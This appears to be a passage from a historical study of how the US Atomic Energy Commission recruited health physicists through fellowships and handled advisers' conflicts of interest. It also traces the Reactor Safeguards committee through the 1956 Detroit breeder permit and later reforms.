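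The Commission wanted people who might otherwise have become ordinary physicists, chemists or engineers. *Radiological Physics*, a Physics Today notice for the 1952–53 school year, called for a bachelor's degree, preferably with a major in one of those subjects. The stipend was $1,500, plus $500 for a wife and $250 for each of up to two children, and the institute paid the tuition. By 1957 the basic stipend had risen to $2,500, with $350 for each dependent. That was probably still a financial sacrifice for a married graduate. In *The Atomic Energy Commission and Nuclear Education*, Poor (1963), the Commission's director of education, listed industrial salaries and modest stipends among the reasons able people didn't go to graduate school.

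Applicants were nevertheless plentiful at the start. The Atomic Energy Commission told the Joint Committee in mid-1950 that a selection committee had chosen 40 fellows from about 190 applicants. Its members came from the two universities, the Oak Ridge laboratory, the institute and the Commission. Nearly five people had applied for each place, compared with about three for each of the Commission's general fellowships that year (436 applicants for 149 awards). Young scientists were evidently willing to consider a career in safety if offered training. However, the comparison covers only one year, and some applicants may have wanted a paid year of graduate school more than a career in health physics.

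Health physics probably still needed its own fellowship program. Physics Today's *AEC Fellows for 1951–52* (1952) lists the fields of 300 graduate students on the general fellowships. Eighty-seven were in physics and only four in biophysics, the listed subject closest to health physics, though students who wanted to work on radiation protection could have applied for the special fellowships instead. The Commission closed the general program in the early 1950s, once the National Science Foundation was offering similar awards, but kept the health physics program because no other agency was likely to train people for the Commission's plants.

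The University of Washington and the University of Kansas had joined the fellowship program by 1957, and Washington's fellows trained at Hanford. Eighteen universities eventually took part, and those that could award a doctorate kept some fellows for a second and third year. Oak Ridge and Brookhaven took fellows for summer training every year, and seven other laboratories took turns.

In the early 1950s the Commission added a fellowship program in industrial hygiene, which trained people to control poisonous materials such as beryllium. It aimed for eight fellows a year, at first at Harvard and the University of Pittsburgh. Pollard and colleagues write that there were sometimes too few qualified applicants even for these places. Meanwhile, the U.S. Public Health Service was offering many more traineeships at schools of public health, and the Commission's program ended in 1963. So the strong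 demand for health physics fellowships in 1950 doesn't show that every safety fellowship would have attracted plenty of good candidates.

### How many people, and at what cost

The first classes were small. Thirteen students finished the regular course in September 1949. Eight of them took jobs in health physics and five went back to school. The next class had 21 students and the one after that 40. By 1957 the Commission was offering at least 75 fellowships a year.

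The fellowship program can't have filled 75 places every year. Pollard and colleagues report 910 health physics fellows by the time it ended in 1973, an average of about 36 a year, or about 55 counting renewals. Either many places stayed empty or the Commission offered fewer in other years.

| Fellowship program | Fellows | Average length (years) | Total cost | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
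| Health physics | 910 | 1.5 | $6,078,000 | $6,700 |
| Advanced health physics | 30 | 2.6 | $597,000 | $19,900 |
| Industrial hygiene | 80 | 1.1 | $466,000 | $5,800 |
| Nuclear science and engineering | 1,380 | 1.8 | $12,960,000 | $9,400 |

The nuclear science and engineering fellowships began in 1957 and mostly prepared people to build nuclear technology. They ran for a shorter time than the health physics program but trained about 50% more people, at twice the total cost. A reactor program needs more engineers than radiation specialists, so this difference does not necessarily mean that safety was neglected.

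The advanced fellowships were for health physicists with at least two years of experience, many of whom had no formal education in the subject. The Commission offered them from 1960 until 1967, by which time it had met most of the need. Each cost about three times as much as an ordinary fellowship, partly because these fellows studied longer.

I know of no official estimate of how many health physicists the program needed, and the Medical Board's call for rapid expansion, as the Commission reported it, included no number. Staffing figures give a rough idea. The Commission and its contractors had 828 people on their health physics staffs in July 1950 and 1,060 by late 1956, counts that include monitors and others whom the figure of 375 probably left out. That is an average increase of about 36 people a year, not counting replacements for those who left. A full class of 75 would have covered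 that growth and left some graduates for hospitals and universities.

One new plant accounts for all of the growth. Savannah River, which the Commission built in South Carolina after 1950 to make material for weapons, had 237 of these people by 1956. Without them, the total would have been 823, slightly fewer than in 1950. Demand for safety staff in those years depended heavily on how much the Commission was building.

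### Did the fellows stay in the field?

The institute surveyed 882 former health physics fellows in 1971, and 823 replied. Of the 661 who had jobs, 82 percent worked in health physics.

| Employer in 1971 | Former fellows | Working in health physics |
|---|---|---|
| Government, other than the Commission | 260 | 242 |
| University teaching | 162 | 145 |
| Industry | 150 | 116 |
| Military | 30 | 16 |
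| The Commission | 6 | 5 |
| Other | 53 | 17 |

This is better evidence about the appeal of safety work than a list of eminent committee members, because it covers nearly everyone who took the training, including those who left the field. In a survey of nuclear science and engineering fellows the same year, 80 percent of those with jobs were in the nuclear field, so people trained for safety were about as likely to stay in their field as people trained for reactors. But the nuclear field was broader than health physics. An engineer could move among many nuclear jobs without leaving the field, while a health physicist who went to design reactors may have counted as having left.

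The specialized training may also partly explain the high figure. A fellow with a year of courses in radiation protection would have found a job in that field more easily than in, say, theoretical physics. In a later survey of all the special fellowships, several people who had left their fields said they would probably have stayed if they had received an attractive offer at graduation.

Each fellowship paid for about a year and a half of study. If the people who didn't answer the survey resembled those who did, the Commission spent roughly $8,100 for each person who stayed in health physics or was still studying it. That was less than half of an ordinary commissioner's annual salary from 1950 onward.

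### From a job to a profession

On 25 June 1956 health physicists met at the University of Michigan and organized the Health Physics Society, with 775 charter members. The Commission and its contractors then employed 1,060 people in radiation protection, and several hundred more worked for universities, hospitals and industry, so the society may have started with about half the people in the field. One of its aims was to improve health physics "as a profession". Morgan was its first president, and its journal, *Health Physics*, first appeared in 1958.

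The society's members were soon considering how to certify health physicists, and by the early 1960s the American Board of Health Physics was examining candidates. Elda Anderson, its first chairman, had worked as a physicist at Los Alamos during the war, then moved into health physics at Oak Ridge and made oversight her career. She also sat on the fellowship board from 1950 to 1961.

The fellows passed the examinations more often than other candidates. Dade Moeller, a health physicist, reported to the society in 1970 that the board had decided on 132 candidates whose graduate training the Commission had supported, and had certified 112 of them, or 85 percent. The rate for all 433 candidates was 64 percent. Only about half of those who had spent at least a year in graduate school with other support passed. The fellowships may have provided better training, but the selection committees had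 also picked promising students, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the courses.

Certification mattered for oversight because the credential belonged to the health physicist, not his employer. A Hanford employee who disagreed with his manager about a dose now had colleagues outside the company and a qualification that other employers recognized. It is less clear how often anyone relied on this.

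### Slow to start, and mostly on contractors' payrolls

Training was a slow way to recruit. The Medical Board's advice was public by July 1947, but more than two years later the regular course had just produced its class of 13. The Commission had assembled the General Advisory Committee in only a few weeks because its members already knew the subject. It could not have recruited health physicists this way because hardly any were available, and a plant that ran all year could not depend on visiting professors.

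A more serious objection is that most health physicists worked for the organizations whose safety they were supposed to check. In late 1956, contractors employed 991 of the 1,060 people in radiation protection, and the Commission employed the other 69. At Hanford, General Electric had 308 and the Commission had one. At Savannah River, contractors had 235 and the Commission had two. More than half of the Commission's 69 were in Idaho and New York, where its offices did some of the protection work themselves.

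A contractor's health physicist also had limited authority. The Commission described his part in enforcing safety on the job as "cautionary and advisory". The supervisor in charge of the work was responsible for it, and the health physicist usually reported to the plant manager. If he thought a job was too dangerous, he might have to persuade the people whose production schedule he was interrupting.

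Someone on site could find a leak or a contaminated glove the same day, which an inspector from Washington could not do. Making supervisors responsible for safety also kept them from treating it as another department's problem. But leaving safety to contractors made the Commission dependent on them for most of its information. According to their records, workers in routine operations received 139 single doses above 3 rems between January 1947 and June 1956, not counting weapons tests. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and the permissible limit was 3.9 rems per quarter.) The Commission called the contractors' radiation safety record excellent, but the contractors' employees had taken most of the measurements.

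In 1971, only six of the 823 fellows who replied to the survey worked directly for the Commission, although by then it also had private reactors to license and inspect. Other government agencies employed more of the fellows working in health physics than industry did, but it isn't clear whether the survey counted people at laboratories such as Oak Ridge, which a company ran for the government, under government or industry. There were 145 fellows teaching in universities, where they could train others.

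## Advisers whose employers held Commission contracts

Many of the Commission's scientific advisers, like its contractors' health physicists, were paid by organizations whose work they were supposed to judge. Enrico Fermi sat on the General Advisory Committee while he was a professor at the University of Chicago, which ran the Argonne laboratory for the Commission. Chicago also employed Edward Teller when he began reviewing reactor hazards. Congress had expected this sort of overlap, and in 1946 it relaxed the criminal law so that part-time advisers could serve.

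### The three laws that Congress waived

Section 12(c) of the 1946 Act allowed members of the GAC and the Commission's other advisory boards to serve without regard to three conflict-of-interest provisions. The Reactor Safeguard Committee was presumably one of those boards.

Under section 109 of the Criminal Code, a government officer could not act as agent or attorney for someone with a claim against the United States, or help with the claim outside his official duties, even without pay. Under section 113, he could not take payment for helping anyone with a contract, claim or similar matter before a federal agency if the government had an interest in it. Section 19(e) of the Contract Settlement Act of 1944, which also dealt with claims, applied for two years after a person left the government if the claim concerned his former duties.

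These rules suited full-time officials, who had no good reason to work for a party dealing with the government, but part-time advisers usually had another employer. Without the waiver, a chemist who advised the Commission for twenty days a year might have committed a crime if his university paid him to negotiate a research contract with the Navy during the rest of the year.

Congress kept the three provisions' ban on compensation only for a "particular matter" that directly involved the Commission or in which it had a direct interest. An adviser's university could therefore pay him to deal with the Navy but not with the Commission.

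The clause covered what an adviser did for his employer and set no rules for the advice he gave the government. He did not have to disclose his employer's contracts, leave the room or abstain. Congress also left in force a separate criminal law that barred anyone with an interest in a company from acting as the government's agent in business with it. GAC members, who only made recommendations, may have assumed that this law did not apply to them.

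### A professor whose university ran a laboratory

A chemistry professor at Berkeley who joined the GAC in 1947, as Glenn Seaborg did, could lawfully keep his chair and salary and collect a daily fee for meetings, even though his university ran Los Alamos for the Commission. He could take part when the committee discussed rebuilding Los Alamos, although a bigger laboratory would probably mean a bigger contract for his university. He could even argue to the Commission, unpaid, that Berkeley deserved a new accelerator.

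He could not accept a fee from the university for negotiating the renewal of the Los Alamos contract. If the university had a financial dispute with the Commission, he could not take a share of whatever it recovered.

His ordinary salary was a harder case. If he spent a week of term preparing the application for the accelerator, a strict lawyer could argue that the university had paid him for a matter directly involving the Commission, though a more lenient one would answer that he would have earned the same money marking examinations. Congress seems to have noticed the difficulty. It had kept the waiver in the 1954 Act as section 163, and *42 U.S.C. § 2203. Advisory committees* allows compensation from "a nonprofit educational institution" even in matters that involve the Commission. This exception did not cover a chemist employed by Monsanto. It was not in the 1946 clause, and Congress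 probably added it when it amended the section in September 1959.

The law left the professor to decide whether to mention the accelerator when the GAC discussed the research budget, and whether to stay quiet or argue for physics in general. His colleagues did not necessarily know what he had asked the Commission for the week before, though a formal declaration might have seemed silly because they all knew where he worked.

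### Who worked for whom

The table groups the early members of both panels by employer, up to 1952. It leaves out those who worked for government agencies and a few whose employers or employers' contracts are uncertain.

| Employer | GAC members | Reactor panel members | Work for the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | Fermi, Smith, Libby | Teller | Ran Argonne |
| University of California | Seaborg | Teller, while at Los Alamos | Ran Los Alamos and the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley |
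| Harvard, Columbia, MIT | Conant, Rabi, Whitman | None | Belonged to the group of nine universities that ran Brookhaven from 1947 |
| Johns Hopkins, Princeton | Wigner (Princeton), appointed in 1952 | Wolman (Johns Hopkins), Wheeler (Princeton) | Belonged to the Brookhaven group; Princeton also had Project Matterhorn from 1951 |
| Caltech | DuBridge; Oppenheimer until 1947 | None | Research in high-energy physics by the early 1950s |
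| Institute for Advanced Study | Oppenheimer from 1947; von Neumann | None | Received some Commission money for von Neumann's computer |
| Bell Telephone Laboratories | Buckley; Fisk, appointed in 1952 | None | A sister company, Western Electric, ran the Sandia weapons laboratory from November 1949 |
| Monsanto | None | Johns | Ran Clinton Laboratories until 1948, then the Mound Laboratory in Ohio |
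| Western Reserve University | None | Friedell | Medical research |
| Du Pont | Worthington | None | None while he served; built Savannah River from 1950 |
| United Fruit | Rowe | None | None known |

Contract totals would be a poor measure of what these employers gained, because most of the money for a laboratory went to its payroll and suppliers. A university running a laboratory received payments toward its overheads, and its scientists got access to expensive equipment. But it had no shareholders, and a professor's salary did not vary with the contract.

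The largest industrial contractors were less well represented. Time reported that two companies held almost half the dollar value of the Commission's contracts with major companies in the late 1940s. One of them, General Electric, had no employee among the early members of either panel. The article also described a report in which the Commission's industrial advisers complained that the Commission had been slow to involve industry. They were concerned that too few companies were getting in, which is a different complaint from favoritism by GAC scientists toward their own universities.

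The same people also reappeared in different posts. James Conant strongly backed David Lilienthal for the chairmanship, according to Mazuzan and Walker, and then spent more than three years advising him. Eugene Wigner and James Fisk both joined the GAC after holding jobs in which they helped build the program.

Recruiters who wanted quick advice had a practical reason to keep calling the same people from the wartime program, who already understood the secrets and usually had clearances.

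### When an adviser's own institution came up

The High Flux Pile, the research reactor that went to Idaho instead of Argonne, is the clearest case of an adviser's institution losing a project. Teller was still a Chicago professor when his committee first objected to the Argonne site, so he was arguing against his own university's interest. His move to Los Alamos a year later may have made it easier for him to maintain that objection.

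Reactor policy is a more doubtful example. If John Manley was right, the GAC at first favored Oak Ridge for reactor development, even though two of its members worked for the university that ran Argonne.

Laboratories with ties to advisers also gained from Commission decisions. In 1948 the Commission agreed to pay for two very large accelerators, the Bevatron at Berkeley, where Seaborg worked, and the Cosmotron at Brookhaven, which I. I. Rabi had helped found. These were probably the two best places in the country for such machines, so their selection is weak evidence of favoritism. A committee with no ties to either laboratory might have made the same choice, or might have pressed harder on whether the country needed both.

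Bell's case is unusual because it is hard to see how the company benefited. Oliver Buckley, the president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was on the GAC when the government asked Bell's parent company to take over Sandia in 1949. The parent company agreed to do it without profit or fee.

Congress did not require anyone to record a withdrawal from discussion under section 12(c). Members may have withdrawn when appropriate, but an outsider could not have checked because most of the committee's letters were highly classified.

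### The banker and the Dixon-Yates contract

The best-documented dispute over an adviser's employer involved Adolphe Wenzell, a vice-president of the investment bank First Boston. In November 1954 the Commission signed a contract with two utility executives, Edgar Dixon and Eugene Yates, whose new company would build a power station at West Memphis, Arkansas. Wenzell had advised the Bureau of the Budget on the project, part-time and without a salary, and First Boston then arranged the company's financing.

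Wenzell was the Budget Bureau's adviser, not the Commission's, so section 12(c) did not protect him. Democrats on the Joint Committee already disliked the contract because they saw it as an attack on the Tennessee Valley Authority. They gained a much better argument when Wenzell's two roles became public early in 1955. President Eisenhower cancelled the project that summer, and the government refused to pay the company's costs, arguing that the conflict of interest had made the contract void.

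The Supreme Court agreed in January 1961, in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* It based its decision on the separate criminal law that Congress had not waived for the Commission's advisers. The majority treated Wenzell as a government agent although he had no authority to sign anything, and did not require proof that he had acted corruptly or cost the public money. The Court held the contract unenforceable even though First Boston had decided to take no fee.

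A GAC member whose company wanted the Commission's business would have had reason to worry about this decision. A professor was probably safer, because the law concerned business entities. But part-time advisers in general could no longer assume that giving advice was too informal to count as acting for the government.

### Expertise and independence

Defenders of the early panels could point out that if Congress had barred anyone whose employer ran, or helped to run, a Commission laboratory, the first GAC would have lost Conant, Fermi, Rabi, Seaborg and Cyril Smith, five of its nine members. The Commission could have found replacements with no connection to the program, but in 1947 such people had not seen the secret data and would have had little basis for contradicting the laboratories.

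That is a good argument against a complete ban but a weaker defense of section 12(c), because Congress could have let the same people serve and required them to step aside when their own institutions were discussed. Fermi, for example, could have advised on bomb production and left the room when the discussion turned to Argonne.

Stepping aside would have worked well for a question about one laboratory, but badly when the GAC considered how to divide money among all the laboratories, because the same five members would have had to leave. Lee DuBridge, who sat on Brookhaven's board, should probably have left too. That would have left J. Robert Oppenheimer, Hartley Rowe and Hood Worthington to advise on the future of the national laboratories, one of the subjects on which the Commission most needed help.

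Another difficulty is that withdrawal only removes an interest that the other members don't share. Most GAC members came from universities, and they all stood to gain from generous federal support for university physics. No rule about particular contracts would have produced a member who doubted that the Commission should fund university physics. The Commission could have appointed economists or skeptical engineers, and it did put industrialists on its reactor location panel, though they had interests of their own.

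The members do not appear to have served their employers' interests in their most important advice. The GAC opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb, even though it would have meant more work for laboratories that Chicago and California ran. Teller's panel repeatedly offended the laboratories. But members had strong views on these major public questions, and their reputations to consider. If employers' interests affected advice, they more likely did so in routine matters, such as whether a laboratory's request for another building was reasonable. Historians have much less evidence about those matters.

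An adviser's job with a contractor could make the public distrust him even if it did not bias his advice. A family living near Argonne in 1948 could have learned that the reactor committee's chairman worked for the university running the laboratory. But they could not read the committee's reports, so they would not have known that he was arguing on their side.

### The conflict-of-interest law of 1962

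By the early 1960s the government employed thousands of part-time consultants. The old criminal laws either covered them by accident or did not apply to them because of special exemptions like section 12(c). In October 1962 Congress replaced most of these laws with Public Law 87-849, which took effect in January 1963.

The new law created a category called the "special government employee", someone the government expects to use for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. This employee has more freedom than a full-time official to work for others. He may generally represent his employer before federal agencies, except in a matter between the government and particular parties that he has worked on for the government. If he has served his own agency for more than 60 days in the past year, he also may not represent his employer in any matter of this kind pending there, even if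 he did not work on it.

The law for people inside the government is now much stricter than section 12(c) was. A special government employee commits a crime if he takes a substantial part in a particular matter, even by giving advice, knowing that he or his employer has a financial interest in it. The official who appointed him can grant a written waiver in advance if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect his work.

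In 1947 the Berkeley professor could discuss his university's laboratory with the GAC but could not take a fee for negotiating its contract. From 1963 he needed a waiver to advise on the contract at all. But because he served only about 25 days a year, he could be paid to represent the university before the Commission on other contracts he had not worked on as an adviser.

The Commission's lawyers were also reviewing new conflict-of-interest regulations with its own employees, according to Atomic Energy Commission minutes that seem to date from May 1966. The commissioners asked for advance notice of any case the staff proposed to discuss with the Department of Justice.

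The waiver is still law, but Congress has repealed the three provisions it refers to, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Section 2203 advisory committees*. Congress has also repealed the section that established the GAC.

The Department of Energy, which inherited the weapons program and most of the laboratories, still takes advice from people who work for its contractors. A 2003 law, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2014), made this easier by requiring the department to treat contractors' employees as its own when deciding whether a group reviewing its laboratory contracts counts as an advisory committee. Groups made up entirely of federal employees are generally exempt from the law that requires advisory committees to meet in public. ExecutiveGov reported in 2026 that the department's new science advisory committee includes staff from Argonne and Livermore.

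### Reactor safety advisers now

Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Teller's panel, now advise the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which does not build reactors. Their conflicts of interest come mostly from ties to companies and laboratories that the NRC regulates or hires.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Bylaws* (2026) require members to file financial disclosures, take annual ethics training, and report possible conflicts before a discussion starts. A member may not take part in reviewing work he did independently of the committee. A member with a conflict may ask factual questions, correct colleagues' mistakes, and offer technical insights, but may not criticize or endorse the work or vote on the report. The final report should name any member who recused himself.

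This rule sensibly answers the old objection that strict rules would waste expertise, since Wigner could have explained the High Flux Pile without judging his own design. But the line between a technical insight and an opinion must often be hard to draw. The committee's chairman can also waive the restrictions in writing after consulting the NRC's lawyers.

People still move between designing reactors and reviewing their safety. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one current member of the advisory committee helped develop small reactor designs at Los Alamos and conducted safety reviews for both the Department of Energy and the NRC. When the committee advertised a vacancy in May 2026, it invited candidates from industry, universities, laboratories and regulators. The notice, the NRC's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026), warns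 that a new member might have to sell securities or give up certain contracts or grants.

Serving on the committee now takes about 100 days a year, well over the 60 days at which the 1962 law tightens its limits on outside work. The NRC may not pay a member for more than 130 days. Teller spent about a week a year on the original committee and kept his other interests. A professor with federal research grants and consulting clients now has much more to lose by joining, and some good candidates probably never apply.

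On 17 November 2026, the NRC published a rule that would limit the committee largely to the reviews the law requires, with an emphasis on novel safety issues. The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a statement that this would focus the members' expertise "where it matters most" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). In July, Democrats had objected to a bill that would limit independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, 2026).

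The new rule also sets a minimum of seven members. The committee has had nine over the past year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Each conflict of interest matters more in a small committee, because the bylaws exclude recused members from the total when the others vote. If two of seven members had worked on a new reactor, the votes of three others would be enough for a major decision about it.

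## The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards becomes a statutory body, 1953 to 1957

In the summer of 1953 almost every American reactor belonged to the Commission. By 1956 electric companies were applying to build their own, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had replaced Teller's panel, was judging plants planned within thirty miles of New York and Detroit. Its members worked part-time, and the Commission did not have to follow their advice. In August 1956 the Commission let a company start building a reactor near Detroit, although the committee thought that nobody had yet shown the reactor would be safe. A year later Congress made the committee a statutory body.

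### More reviews, with companies waiting

The full committee met seven times between the spring of 1954 and April 1955, according to Mazuzan and Walker, about twice as often as Teller's panel had. If the meetings still lasted about two days, they took up two weeks a year. Subcommittees also met before each one to review particular reactors. The general manager, Kenneth Nichols, recommended a full-time staff to analyze hazards, and the Commission created one in April 1955, but the committee continued to review reactors.

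Waiting while reviewers argued about a reactor was harder for a company than for a government laboratory, because the company had partners, contracts and a planned opening date. Some commissioners were impatient too. Willard Libby told his colleagues early in 1955 that the great hazard was that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

Power companies also wanted their plants close to their customers, so designers offered strong, gastight buildings instead of the empty land that Teller's panel had asked for. The plant at Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, was to have double containment. The reviewers therefore had to judge whether a building would hold after an accident that nobody had seen, which was harder than checking a plant's distance from the nearest town.

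In February 1956 Senator Hickenlooper wrote to the committee to ask whether the reactor at Shippingport, near Pittsburgh, would endanger the people around it. A month later Libby sent him a long reply for the Commission, which spoke on behalf of its advisory committee.

Rogers McCullough was still chairman at the end of 1956, and Manson Benedict, by then at MIT, was still a member. In their account of the Detroit reactor, Mazuzan and Walker name only two other members, Harvey Brooks, a professor of engineering and applied physics at Harvard, and Donald Rogers of the Allied Chemical and Dye Corporation. They don't explain how the Commission found these two. McCullough and Benedict both came from the panels that the Commission had merged, so the Commission began with people it already knew. Four names are too few to show whether it later recruited more widely.

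### A breeder reactor on Lake Erie

The Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium headed by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison, wanted to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, on the western shore of Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The plant would produce 100,000 kilowatts of electricity.

The reactor was a fast breeder. Most reactors slow neutrons down before they split more atoms, but a fast reactor does not. A breeder also turns uranium-238, which is useless as ordinary fuel, into plutonium at least as quickly as it consumes its uranium-235. Liquid sodium would carry heat away from the core. Sodium does this very well, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

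The company talked to the reviewers long before it applied. In the spring of 1955 Brooks, Benedict and Rogers met its engineers twice and provisionally accepted the site, without first asking for a prototype in a remote place. The full committee was more doubtful when it discussed the plans in June. It wanted experiments to confirm the company's calculations before it would consider recommending that such a reactor run so close to a populated area.

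One of these experiments went wrong that autumn. A reactor is safer if its chain reaction weakens as it heats up, but in the Experimental Breeder Reactor-I, the Commission's small breeder in Idaho, the reaction sometimes strengthened instead. On 29 November scientists there raised the reactor's power while cutting the flow of coolant, knowing that the fuel might melt. The operator misunderstood an order and began shutting the reactor down with a slow mechanism. The chief scientist triggered the fast one, but the whole incident took less than two seconds, and part of the core melted. Analysts later concluded that the fuel rods had bent in the heat, which strengthened the reaction.

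The company filed its application in January 1956. In March one of its physicists, Wayne Jens, described three hypothetical accidents to the subcommittee. He had calculated the energy of only one, which was equivalent to five tons of TNT. The subcommittee agreed that nobody could judge the reactor without more work on such accidents.

### The letter of 6 June

The full committee met in Chicago on 3 June. Cisler and his engineers presented their case with help from Hans Bethe, a consultant to the project. The members then talked in private, and three days later McCullough sent their conclusions to Kenneth Fields, who had succeeded Nichols as general manager.

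McCullough wrote that the members had seen no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe at Lagoona Beach. But they thought there was "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run there without danger to the public. They doubted that the company would have the information by 1959 or 1960, when it hoped to start up, unless the Commission did much more research on fast reactors. Even if it did, they found it "impossible to say" whether the research would be finished in time.

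| Open question | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Could the reaction strengthen with heat, as it had in Idaho? | Tests with a new core in the Idaho reactor, and a clear demonstration that the Detroit design could not behave this way to the same degree |
| Would the reactor's stabilizing effects prevent a meltdown in any conceivable circumstances? | Simulator studies and experiments, then a gradual start-up |
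| Could melted fuel collect into a new critical mass and break open the building? | Calculations, mock-ups of a melting core, and a structure that would keep falling pieces apart |
| Would so large a fast reactor behave as the designers expected? | More emphasis on the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, a larger breeder planned for Idaho |

The last request was awkward for the company, because the second Idaho breeder was not due to run until 1959 either.

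Brooks explained the letter to the Commission's staff on 21 June. He said every member had accepted it as a compromise, but that it reflected the views of a cautious majority that included Benedict. Brooks belonged to a more optimistic minority. He put his own confidence in the proposed experiments at about 95 percent and some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 percent. He also wrote that the committee should take the most conservative view of a hazard and let the Commission decide how much risk to accept.

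In another letter, he regretted the lack of a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that many could be "matters of apparently trivial detail" that still affected safety. He was right about this reactor, where a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium in October 1966, three years after startup. Some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

### Murray reads out the conclusions

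The public learned of the committee's doubts because two commissioners were defending their budget. On 28 June 1956 Clarence Cannon, chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, complained that private companies were making little progress with reactors. The Commission had not yet decided whether to give the Detroit company a permit, but Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend.

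Thomas Murray testified the next day and read the committee's conclusions into the record to show why the Commission needed more research money. He also went to see Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee. Anderson later wrote that Murray feared the Commission would ignore the warning and grant the permit. Murray and Strauss often clashed, so this fear may not have been his only motive.

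Anderson demanded the whole letter. Harold Price, who directed the licensing staff, thought it would mislead anyone who hadn't followed the discussions around it. The other commissioners worried about setting a precedent and argued that disclosure would make their advisers less independent. On 13 July they sent Anderson a copy but asked him to keep it "administratively confidential", and his staff director returned it the same day.

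Three days later Anderson told G. Mennen Williams what the committee had concluded. Williams was the governor of Michigan, where the company wanted to build, and he was angry that nobody had informed him. He asked the Commission for the letter, but Fields refused and offered him the public parts of the company's application instead.

The commissioners voted on 1 August. The company had by then promised to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted, and Price's staff recommended a permit. Murray asked McCullough whether the committee had changed its views since June. McCullough said it had not, and Murray voted no. Strauss, Libby and Harold Vance voted yes, while John von Neumann was too ill to take part. Murray wanted the press release to mention that the vote was not unanimous, but the others refused.

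The Commission issued the permit on 4 August and stressed that the company could build the reactor but not run it until it had answered the safety questions. Anderson accused the Commission of "star chamber" proceedings, and Representative Chet Holifield asked President Eisenhower to have the permit withdrawn. Both men also wanted the government to build reactors itself, and 1956 was an election year. At the end of the month, three labor unions petitioned for a hearing. Williams, however, accepted his own study committee's finding that the permit's conditions adequately protected the public.

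### How the reviewers took it

The agency appears to have overruled its safety reviewers in secret, which would be a good reason for a scientist to refuse such work. A reviewer is paid little and may annoy his friends, so he presumably serves because he expects his judgment to count. If the agency can secretly set his advice aside, he also lends his name to decisions he opposed.

But a week after the vote, McCullough wrote to his colleagues that the Commission had "not gone against the advice of the Committee". The Commission had tied the project to its research on fast reactors, as the Committee had asked, and he called the result "temporarily a happy solution". His response fits the view he had published with colleagues that nobody could do better than "an acceptable calculated risk" in reactor safety. It also fits Brooks's opinion that the Commission should decide how much risk to take.

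McCullough was a chairman who wanted his colleagues to agree with him, so his letter shows what he hoped they would think. Members who wanted a full prototype at a remote site had less reason to be happy. They could still object when the company applied to run the reactor, but by then the company would have spent a lot of money on the site.

Mazuzan and Walker mention no resignation over the Detroit reactor, but a member could have left quietly, as an engineer on Teller's panel had done. The secrecy was incomplete because Murray had read out the conclusions a month before the vote. If he had kept quiet, members who disagreed with the permit would have had to choose between accepting it in silence and breaking a confidence.

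Most members also wanted to keep some secrecy. In October, when the commissioners discussed publishing the committee's reports, Libby warned that good people might not stay if the public could learn their individual positions. Murray, who favored publication, agreed to summaries without names. The Joint Committee had meanwhile asked for copies of the reports, which McCullough opposed. He telephoned the other members at the Commission's request, and they agreed to hand over the reports, but a majority did not want this to become the custom. They may have feared lawyers and reporters, or thought they would be less frank. The members' position on secrecy was closer to Strauss's than to Murray's.

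### What Congress wrote into law

Anderson introduced a bill in March 1957 to give the committee a legal basis and publish its reports. The Commission disliked it. Fields predicted that the members would have more work and write less candid reports, and he noted that the Commission would lose some authority over how the committee was organized. But Anderson got his proposals attached to the Price-Anderson Act, which provided government money to cover the damage from a large reactor accident. General Electric had told the Joint Committee that it would stop work on a power station near Chicago if Congress didn't provide this protection. The Commission wanted the act badly enough to accept Anderson's proposals, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 September.

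The main provisions are still in the U.S. Code. The Commission appointed up to fifteen members for four-year terms. The members chose their own chairman and received expenses and a fee for each day they worked, though Congress did not set the amount. They were to advise on the hazards of existing and proposed reactors and on whether safety standards were adequate. Congress also applied to them the conflict-of-interest waiver that covered the Commission's other advisers.

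The act also required the committee to review every application for a power or test reactor and to issue a public report on it. The review requirement closed a gap evident in December 1956, when the Commission announced plans to approve two small reactors, one of them a test reactor, that the committee had not reviewed. Price assured the commissioners that the committee would review both before they ran.

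Congress did not give the committee a veto. Holifield proposed an amendment to forbid the Commission to license any reactor that the members reported against, which he said would give them "some teeth", but the House overwhelmingly rejected it. The Commission could still have approved the Detroit reactor under the new law, but the committee's report would have been public.

### More standing and more work

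Legal standing probably made membership more attractive in some ways. The Commission could no longer abolish the committee or stop sending it difficult cases. Mazuzan and Walker write that the Joint Committee and interested members of the public came to respect the committee's reports, partly because of its members' prestige. Many outsiders wrongly believed that the committee had the final word on safety. A scientist who wanted his advice to matter could see that ignoring it would embarrass the Commission.

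The new law also gave the members more routine work. In 1960 the Yankee Atomic Electric Company made minor design changes after the committee had approved its plant in Massachusetts. The Commission's staff testified that the changes did not affect safety, but the hearing examiner, who was a lawyer, would not proceed until the committee had reviewed them. This took forty-five days. Such reviews took up the time of people who had other jobs, and were probably not very interesting.

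Libby's fear about individual positions was never properly tested, because Congress required a report from the committee and not from each member. Ten to fifteen experts had to agree on a short public letter, and Mazuzan and Walker describe these letters as rather bland. Members could still argue freely in private, but they were less candid on paper, as Fields had expected, and the public learned little about their arguments.

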